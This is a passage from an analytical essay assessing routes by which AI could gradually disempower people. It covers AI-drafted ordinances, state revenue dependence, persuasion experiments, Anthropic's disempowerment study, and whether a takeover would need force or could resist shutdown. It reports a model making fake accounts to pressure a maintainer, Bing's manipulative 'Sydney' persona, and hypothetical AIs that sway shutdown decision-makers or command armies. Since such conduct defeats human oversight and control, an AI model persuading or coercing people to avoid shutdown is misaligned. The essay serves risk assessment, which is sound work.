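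The text also had mistakes. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that it referred to a zoning district the city apparently does not have. The water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that the council had adopted the ordinance on 9 March, but by May the city manager had apologised in a public notice and the city was considering a 90-day suspension. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

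ChatGPT influenced the wording of local law, and the council let that wording through because it wasn't paying attention. But Spell was the one who gained power, because Spell could now produce an ordinance without a lawyer or a planning department. There is no sign that ChatGPT was pursuing aims of its own. The episode is good evidence that elected officials will approve AI text they haven't examined. It is also evidence that they can withdraw it within months when residents complain.

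Congressional staff also use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, but Congress has better checks. Congressional lawyers say that fixing those drafts takes longer than writing them would have, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). For now, this limits how much drafting Congress can usefully delegate. The limit may not last, since better models will make fewer errors and lawyers will have less reason to read every line.

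Albania appears to have gone furthest, by giving an AI system the title of minister. Presidential decrees of September 2025 appointed the government and made the prime minister responsible for Diella, a "virtual minister" that the government had presented as a way to fight corruption. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the provisions on Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026, but its reasoning left Diella with no powers. The judges held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the decision published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). The decrees could have legal effect only on the prime minister, and there was no constitutional office-holder whose appointment the court could review. The headline of 24 ore's *Nuk është funksionar,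 por platformë AI* (2026) likewise described Diella as an AI platform, not an official.

The ruling settles who is legally responsible, but it can't show how often officials follow Diella's advice. Critics suspect that humans kept control and used the AI to avoid blame, which would be the opposite of an AI takeover. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the system a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money.

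| Case | What AI did | Who kept the legal power | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsland, Georgia | Wrote ordinances and policies | The city council | The council rescinded the data centre ordinance |
| US Department of Transportation | Was to draft proposed rules | Department officials | Officials can reject a draft and courts can overturn a rule |
| US Congress | Wrote text for bills | Members of Congress | Lawyers correct the text and members vote on it |
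| Albania | Held a minister's title | The prime minister | The government can stop using it |

All four cases pass Sienicki and Sienicki's test. Officials have delegated analysis and drafting, and have sometimes stopped checking the results, but the cases don't show an AI system holding a public power that nobody could withdraw. An assessor can treat them as evidence for the early steps of the route, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely the later steps are.

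### Why states bargain with their citizens

Officials' bad habits matter less while governments have strong reasons to serve the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken those reasons. States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, so people could demand something in return. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI companies could also spend part of their profits on shaping policy to increase their earnings.

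In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) develop the same idea from the point of view of the powerful. They say that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A government has a reason to build schools if it expects to tax the engineers who will come out of them. Parents might still want human teachers after AI can do every job, but the government would get no return from paying those teachers.

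Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply shares like oil's in those two countries, governments would depend less on what ordinary people earn. Taxes on shopping could hide the change, because people who live on government payments and pay tax when they spend them are only returning some of the state's own money.

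Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. Most no longer work or serve in the army, and they cost the state a lot, yet democracies treat them well because they vote. If votes are enough, people could lose their jobs to AI and keep their political power. Drago and Laine could reply that votes count only while those in office have to respect the result. A president who ignored an election today would need clerks, police and soldiers to go along with it, and many might refuse. Automation could remove that need. The case against relying on votes therefore depends on AI replacing the people who carry out orders, a stronger condition than replacing most taxpayers.

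The argument from dependence has another gap, which matters more for a risk budget. A ruler who no longer needs citizens is still human, so the argument leads most directly to rule by a few people, which needs its own entry in the budget. It leads to AI control only if the rulers also hand over their own decisions, through the kind of delegation that could leave a minister with 15 staff. Competition between states might push them to do so, but a dictator who had worked to escape dependence on generals and clerks would have good reason to avoid depending on an AI.

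### What oil states show

Governments that rely on oil revenue already need their citizens less than most, so they offer a partial test. Many political scientists have found that oil makes authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic, an effect they call the resource curse.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged that finding. They pointed out that bad government can cause reliance on resources, since a badly run dictatorship may depend on oil because it has driven away other industries. Countries also differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure, such as their histories. To deal with these problems, they assembled data from 1800 to 2006 and used statistical models that compare each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They also looked at 53 countries that relied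 heavily on resources, and judged that at most eight might have suffered a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data with the same models, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but found that oil strongly inhibited moves to democracy after about 1980.

| Period | Countries with at least $100 of oil income per person, compared with the rest |
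|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Became democratic at almost exactly the same rate |
| After 1980 | Became democratic at less than half the rate |

With a higher cut-off of $500 per person, countries below it were five times as likely to become democratic after 1980. The result held when Andersen and Ross put the break at any year from 1982 to 1990. They also criticised the conclusion drawn from the 53 countries, because one can't judge the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it. Most of the 53 had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further and faster.

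Their explanation is that before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and could pay for patronage without taxing their people. The timing fits, but oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s. Both changes brought rulers more money, so it is hard to say how much of the effect was due to nationalisation alone.

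If the same pattern held for AI, it would matter a lot who received the income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource. This could protect people who had lost their wages, but it would also give governments the kind of revenue that helped oil-rich rulers stay in office. Leaving the profits with private companies would avoid that danger but would make governments dependent on those companies.

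Norway shows that oil money need not have this effect. Before it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and an active press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is still a limited test, because the government gets most of its revenue from its people in other ways, and they staff the whole state.

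Oman is a more surprising exception because it is not a democracy. Between 1995 and 2014 it had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly more than $8,000 a year, and both had long-serving autocrats. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that AI-rich rulers would share that fear, since surveillance could reveal a revolt early.

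The oil studies mostly concern autocracies that fail to become democracies, so they give much less reason to expect established democracies to collapse. They also measure a delay in democratization. Suppose autocracies without oil had a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming democratic and those with oil had a 1 per cent chance (both figures are invented). After a century, 13 per cent of the first group and 37 per cent of the second would still be autocracies. That is a large difference, but most of the oil states would have become democracies.

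AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run ministries and guard palaces, and their wells can run dry, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. A fully automated state would have neither constraint. The oil evidence supports the direction of Drago and Laine's argument, but no fully automated state has existed, so an assessor can't use that evidence to estimate how large the effect would be.

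### What existing safeguards would have to withstand

Governments have adapted to new technology before, and several safeguards against this route already exist. Courts are the most immediate. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former federal officials' warnings that judges may overturn American rules written with AI. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes one worry, that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend. The need to justify decisions in court puts useful pressure on agencies, but it may fade as AI gets better at writing convincing explanations, including for decisions it made on other grounds. Judges would have to recognize those explanations, cope with far more rules, and avoid relying on the same systems for their own research. Someone must also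 be able to bring a case. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found the 39 members of parliament lacked standing to raise a dispute between state powers.

A constitution can reserve public powers for people, and the Albanian judges read theirs that way. Such a rule protects against an AI that openly claims an office, but it does little about a prime minister who signs whatever the AI recommends, because the signature satisfies the law. The rule would also have to survive a government that wanted to change or ignore it and no longer needed public consent. Norway's example suggests such rules have the best chance if a country has working institutions before the new revenue arrives.

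Legislators can also ban AI from particular tasks. A California lawmaker wants to stop people from using it to write the state's laws (NSPR, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used*, 2026). Such a ban is hard to enforce because a finished bill may not show whether AI wrote it. In Fulton County, Georgia, commissioners argued after one of them said that AI had fully or partly drafted agenda items (WSB-TV, *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds*, 2026).

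A rule requiring human review is easier to adopt and to satisfy on paper. Spell told Transformer that every Kingsland ordinance receives human review, though some of his sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. A stronger rule would specify what the reviewer has to do. An agency might have to keep enough staff to write some rules without AI, or plant errors in drafts and record how many the reviewers catch. Both take time and money, so the rule would face pressure from ministers who want savings and from the fear that other countries are moving faster.

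Rival AI systems might do better than tired human reviewers. An opposition party, a trade union and a newspaper could each use its own system to check every bill for clauses that harm the people it serves. Advocacy groups already use chatbots to write legislative text, according to Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). This could give ordinary people expert help that only large companies can now afford. But Raw Story names Claude and ChatGPT among the chatbots that both congressional staff and outside groups use. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on shared models may fail together, and a flaw in one widely used model could mislead a government and its critics in the same way. Richer groups could also buy more computing power than poorer ones. And an opposition whose AI finds a harmful clause still needs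 a parliament with the power to remove it, as Kingsland's council had when its residents complained.

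## Trace the persuasive route: what experiments on AI influence show

Kingsland's council withdrew its data centre ordinance because residents noticed it and complained. Most safeguards against the economic and political routes also depend on people noticing that control is shifting and caring enough to act. AI systems that influenced what people noticed and wanted could weaken many of those safeguards at once.

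### What persuasion would have to achieve

To disempower people permanently, persuasion would have to maintain their consent to a transfer of control, or keep them from noticing it, until they had lost every realistic means of taking control back. After that, their opinion of the change would make no practical difference. Winning one election would not be enough, because the losing side can try again a few years later.

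The number of people an AI would have to persuade could vary widely. Giving AI systems public powers by referendum would take millions of votes, while a system trying to stay in operation might need to convince only the few engineers and officials who could shut it down.

An assessor also has to ask whose aims the persuasion serves. A misaligned AI could manipulate people for its own ends. A political party could use an obedient AI to win arguments, but the party would then gain the power, so the case would count as rule by a few humans. People could also come to depend on AI for their opinions and decisions because they like the help, without anyone trying to steer them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this dependence "enfeeblement" and lists it separately from the risks of misaligned AI.

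In the main persuasion experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue, so the results measure how well AI can persuade people but not whether it would try to without being told. Some evidence on that question comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in October 2026 that a model had made fake accounts during a test to pressure a software maintainer.

### What one conversation can do

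Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known election experiment in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them, and then rated them again. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Polskie Radio, the rise was roughly four times what earlier experiments had found for video advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

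The team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American, and found larger effects. Smithsonian Magazine reports an average shift of ten points in those countries, and of 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. One plausible reason is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump but had thought much less about psychedelics. A gradual transfer of control would raise many unfamiliar questions, such as who should check an agency's drafts, and people may be easier to persuade on those than on a presidential race.

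*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, is the main source on a wider range of issues. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes on average. Their views shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

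It was unclear whether AI could out-persuade skilled people until *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them directly. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which reduced its lead but did not eliminate it. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence.

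The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026 and found that most of these effects had disappeared.

| Experiment | Size | Shift straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | More than 2,300 people | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British political issues | More than 91,000 conversations | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% after a month, for the one model followed up |
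| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British policies | 16,088 conversations | 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans, among those who replied later | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months, nothing detectable for humans |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 2,888 people | 21p of £1 for AI, 7p for canvassers | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |

### Why the models were persuasive, and what it cost in accuracy

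In the 2025 trials, giving the models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade added less than half a point on average, although people often worry about this kind of persuasion. A basic instruction to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling the models to use facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values did less, and some of these approaches did worse than the basic instruction.

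In the later trials, the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

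The 2025 team also trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model adds about 1.6 points. A few rich companies are therefore unlikely to monopolize persuasive AI, but its wider availability also makes it harder to control.

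The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the 2025 researchers told a version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all the conditions they tested.

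The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. One model that the researchers told to make things up did not become significantly more persuasive. A ban on false statements would therefore leave much of AI's persuasive power intact, since a system could still overwhelm people with true but one-sided claims. In the 2026 trials, people's sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with how many of its claims were false, which is a problem for anyone relying on the public to catch a dishonest AI.

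### What people hand over by choice

An AI doesn't have to persuade someone who asks it what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provides evidence on this kind of dependence from a study of Claude users. Its lead authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation has disempowerment *potential* if it could push someone in one of those directions.

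The researchers studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. A mild case might involve the AI failing to correct a small factual error, and a severe case might involve it confirming a delusion. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
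|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as people acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some people would have regretted their actions without telling Claude, so the true rates may be higher.

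Most of the troubling conversations were about personal life. Some users asked Claude whether their partner was abusive and accepted its judgement. Others had it write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Anthropic stresses that these users were "not being passively manipulated", because they asked for the judgements and scripts themselves and rarely pushed back. The Kingsland city manager similarly used ChatGPT to write policies, but those policies affected the whole town.

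Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied. A company that trained its models only to win approval might therefore make them more disempowering. Sharma's team tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training and found that optimising for its scores had little effect on how often replies were disempowering.

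The trend over time is harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

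The study also covers only one company's product, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't track whether a person becomes more dependent over several months. The raters were Claude models judging Claude's own conversations, although in a validation test more than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. There was no comparison group, so some of these users might have taken equally bad advice from a friend or a horoscope.

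Even perfect measurements of this kind would not show humanity losing control. If an AI misleads a million people about a million different relationships, their mistakes don't change who runs civilisation. They could if one widely used model pushed everybody in the same direction, or if many of its users held public office. Sharma and colleagues suggest another route to losing control. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if the work they do with AI reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone.

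### How culture could drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could change what people believe and value without anyone intending it to. It treats culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread, a little as genes do. An idea can spread without benefiting people, but until now it has always needed people to carry it. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them to thrive. Ideas that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to other communities.

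AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to take over more of this work. Ideas could then spread because AI systems understand them easily, pass them on easily or benefit from them. An ideology that ruined its human followers might survive if machines kept repeating it. AI could also test new messages much faster than societies develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" against them. People took years, for example, to become wary of spam and social media addiction.

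The outcome need not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI produced most of what people read, watched and discussed.

Their main early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can spread through AI systems, but the harm was small, and people still chose what to spread and what to suppress. Users shared the conversations because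 they found them entertaining, and companies then adjusted their products to suppress the personality.

The cultural argument also makes it hard to say what would count as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes people's preferences, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. A change in values after contact with AI could therefore be manipulation, moral progress or ordinary drift. An assessor would have to judge how the change happened, perhaps by asking whether people could still find opposing views and act on them.

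Persuasion experiments can't settle whether such a drift is under way, because they compare people who have talked to a persuasive AI with people who have not. If AI slowly changed the news, entertainment and advice everyone receives, both groups would drift together and comparing them would show no difference. There is therefore little evidence for or against the cultural argument.

### Whether small effects could add up to a transfer of control

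The best reason to doubt the persuasive route is that the effects fade. An AI that persuaded people today would lose most of that influence within a year, which is a poor basis for permanent rule. But the experiments tested only one or a few conversations, and people who use an assistant every day have many more, which could renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

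A calculation with invented numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 12 points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives each month. Three months after a single conversation, less than 1 point remains. If the person has the same conversation every month and the effects add up in full, the shift eventually reaches 20 points after each conversation and falls to 8 before the next. Three months after the last conversation, about 1 point remains. The effects might not add up in full, since people get bored and have fewer opinions left to change. Even if they did, the AI would have to keep people's attention until they could no longer reverse what they had agreed to.

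Most people don't want to give their limited attention to politics. Participants in the 2026 trials were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, they could have closed the window. Hackenburg's team notes that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms can require users to prove who they are. An AI assistant can reach people more easily because they come to it. Hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so an AI with aims of its own would not need to find an audience. But it would need to work its case into answers about other things, which is a different task from the open debates in these trials.

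Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out. The AI had no opponent in these experiments, but real politics is full of competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai point out. A cheap model trained to persuade can match an expensive one, so each side could have its own. Warnings also help a little. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

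Rival AI persuaders can cancel each other out only if they disagree about whether to give AI more responsibility. Two parties could use AI to argue against each other on taxes while both used it to argue for giving AI more responsibility, because each expected to gain from it. Developers also decide which positions their models will argue for, and if most campaigns used the same few models, those choices would affect every side. People who oppose delegation could still argue against it, but they would be competing with systems that beat world champion debaters in text. People may do better than AI face to face or among friends, but no one has yet run a comparable test in either setting.

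The gap in scale between these experiments and permanent disempowerment remains very large. The biggest estimated shift, 26.5 points, was in opinions on ordinary policy questions, measured immediately after a conversation. No experiment has asked people to give up their means of removing an AI from power, and people may resist that much more strongly than a change in transport policy. An average shift among strangers is also a poor guide to how well an AI could persuade a few officials. A minister's AI assistant might have years to earn trust and would have a record of which arguments had worked before, but the minister would also have colleagues, rivals and journalists watching for mistakes.

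An assessor therefore has little basis for giving persuasion its own probability of causing permanent disempowerment. Persuasion fits more clearly into the estimates for the other routes, because it makes people less likely to object in time.

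## Check whether the route depends on force after all

People might realize they have lost control, and try to regain it, only after AI systems run most of the economy and the government. They would still have armies, and the machines would still need electricity. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes President Trump saying that we "always have something to stop them".

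A critic can use this to strengthen the objection that AI risk depends on existing weapons. An AI might become rich, trusted and indispensable without hurting anybody. But it would keep control only if it could defeat anyone who tried to switch it off, or frighten them out of trying. For that it would need its own weapons or command of somebody else's. The last step would therefore depend on weapons after all, and the outcome would belong under nuclear war or pandemics.

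It is hard to dispute that lasting control needs some force behind it. Even a landlord can evict a tenant only because the police will come if the tenant refuses to leave. But the force need not involve a nuclear exchange or a pathogen, or kill many people. East Germany's rulers stayed in power for forty years mainly through police, informers and a guarded border, with Soviet troops in reserve. An assessor therefore has to ask how much force an AI would need and what kind.

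### Four ways the last step could go

| Case | How it might happen | Would a weapon-based budget count it? |
|---|---|---|
| No force | People never make a serious attempt to take control back | No |
| Threats or policing without mass killing | Automated police arrest anyone who tries to shut the systems down | No |
| Mass death without weapons of mass destruction | People lose the land, energy or food they need to live | Only if it lists that hazard |
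| Mass killing with existing weapons | An AI releases a pathogen or starts a nuclear war | Yes |

Threats can work with few deaths. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about one in 9,000 of the country's inhabitants. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht too, and most of the Dutch army surrendered the same day. Germany also had an invading army in the country, so the Dutch had good reason to believe the threat. An AI might not need to control people closely either. Bales suggests that it could remove the danger humans pose by denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

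Mass death could occur without weapons and without anyone intending it. Bales notes that even AI systems that each use few resources could leave people without enough to live on if there were enough of them, just as locusts can strip a field. A budget with entries for famine or environmental damage might include some of these deaths, but only if its author had considered AI as a cause.

Nuclear weapons could also give an AI control without killing anyone. If it commanded missiles and people gave in rather than risk a launch, there would be no nuclear war. The critic would be right that control rested on a known weapon, but an estimate of the risk from nuclear *war* would not include this outcome. An assessor who widened the entry to cover anything that depends on nuclear weapons would have to estimate how likely an AI is to get hold of them and use them to take control, which is part of estimating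 the risk from AI.

A single history can pass through several of these cases, but it is still one entry in the budget. For example, an AI might gain control peacefully, enforce it for a century and then let most people starve.

### Whether a government could pull the plug

The critic also assumes that governments could switch off an AI that did not fight back. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), concludes that American officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully today. Officials might not know where the system was running. Many data centres have backup power on site, which kept them running when they lost grid power in two recent events. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown. Colgan's team thinks cutting the power would be most useful against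 a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials could identify.

In a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse emergency, in which a hostile AI has spread around the world or is about to. Vermeer examines three things the United States might try on its own:

- exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground
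- shutting down the internet
- releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one

A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so computers inside might survive while the public lost its electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network working, and a program built to hunt down the AI might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three methods is likely to be reliable, though the paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

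An AI that had killed nobody might provoke people into using nuclear weapons against it. An assessor could reasonably attribute the resulting nuclear war to either AI or nuclear weapons.

Governments have not settled whether or how to shut AI down either. American lawmakers want kill switches, but Frazier warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that nobody has made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

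These findings weaken the critic's assumption that people can always turn the machines off, but most of them describe governments that have not prepared. Parliaments could pass emergency laws and require companies to register large data centres. A government that believed its survival was at stake might not wait for a court, and if it cut the power, backup generators would eventually run out of fuel. The evidence suggests that a shutdown today would be slow and messy, but gives little reason to think an AI could hold out against a determined state.

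### Why people might not use the force they have

An AI could get an army on its side instead of defeating it. Soldiers, police officers and power engineers follow orders from institutions, and an AI with enough influence over those institutions could shape the orders. It could also pay or persuade people, as the system in Ord's illustration does. As armed forces automate, there would be fewer soldiers who could refuse orders.

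An AI that ruled through hired guards or armed drones might not have to win a war, but it would still need force. This route belongs with threats and policing, and it may turn violent if some units refuse to go along. It would also be fragile at first, because people who change sides for money can change back. Governments have more reason to check who commands their drones than who drafts their planning rules, and replacing an army with machines takes years of conspicuous spending.

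Dependence might make people unwilling to use force even if they had it. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, makes this case. It argues that competition would push firms and governments to hand important systems to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue, so the most powerful AI would probably already be running much of the economy by the time it became dangerous. In the essay's example, a hospital that uses AI goes from saving 100 patients a week to saving 200, and removing the AI would then mean letting 100 more people die each week.

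The essay also describes how the American government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute when Thomas Edison died in 1931. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The power failures in Texas in 2021 killed some 700 people, which gives an idea of how deadly a long deliberate shutdown might be.

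But people put up with much greater hardship when they think the alternative is worse. Countries at war have lived through years of rationing, blockade and bombing. Nobody in 1931 thought they would lose their freedom by keeping the lights on, so the Edison episode shows only that people dislike pointless blackouts. MIRI's essay also notes that AI is making it easier to switch between software systems. If so, people could replace a suspect AI with a different one and keep the hospital running. Dependence would protect the suspect system only if the alternatives shared its faults or obeyed it, or if it ran too much for anyone to replace it in time.

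People might also never agree that the time to resist had come. According to MIRI's essay, each new system will look too weak to justify a shutdown until it is too useful to give up, and respectable experts will always be available to argue that one more step is safe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how officials might handle the uncertainty. It describes four sessions of RAND exercises in 2025 in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and nobody knew at first who was responsible. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they could not do both. Players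 in all four sessions also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the machines and infrastructure at risk.

These were two-hour games about an open attack. A slow transfer of control would give people more time, but less evidence that anything was wrong. However, revolts and wars have often started without any agreement that the moment was right, and sometimes over something trivial. Governments could also decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, such as an AI copying itself without permission. And although uncertainty about when to act might make people wait, they can still resist later as long as they keep the means to do so.

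Permanent control without any force would probably need more than one of these reasons to hold. Dependence and uncertainty could keep people from acting for years, and in that time machines could replace the soldiers and engineers a later government would need. If people rebelled earlier, the AI would have to use force or give in. Control without force therefore looks harder to achieve than people who argue it is possible sometimes suggest, but an AI could keep control through threats and policing, without an existing weapon of mass destruction.

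### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company, a trading company that came to rule tens of millions of people, provides a partial historical test of whether the route depends on force. By 1757 the Company had traded in Bengal for about a century, and since 1717 a grant from the Mughal emperor had exempted its trade from customs duties. Bengal's ruler, the nawab, governed with little interference from the emperor. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it for the Company, and in June 1757 he led about 3,000 soldiers against the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey.

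Much of the larger army never fought. Clive had already made a deal with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, and powerful bankers also wanted the nawab gone. About 20 of the Company's soldiers died. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company and its officers enormous sums for their help. When he could not pay, the Company replaced him in 1760 with Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts.

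Mir Qasim then tried to regain control. He built up his own army, and in 1763 he abolished internal customs duties for all traders, which removed the advantage the Company's men had over other traders. War followed, and in October 1764 the Company defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar. The next year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The nawab kept his title and formal responsibility for justice.

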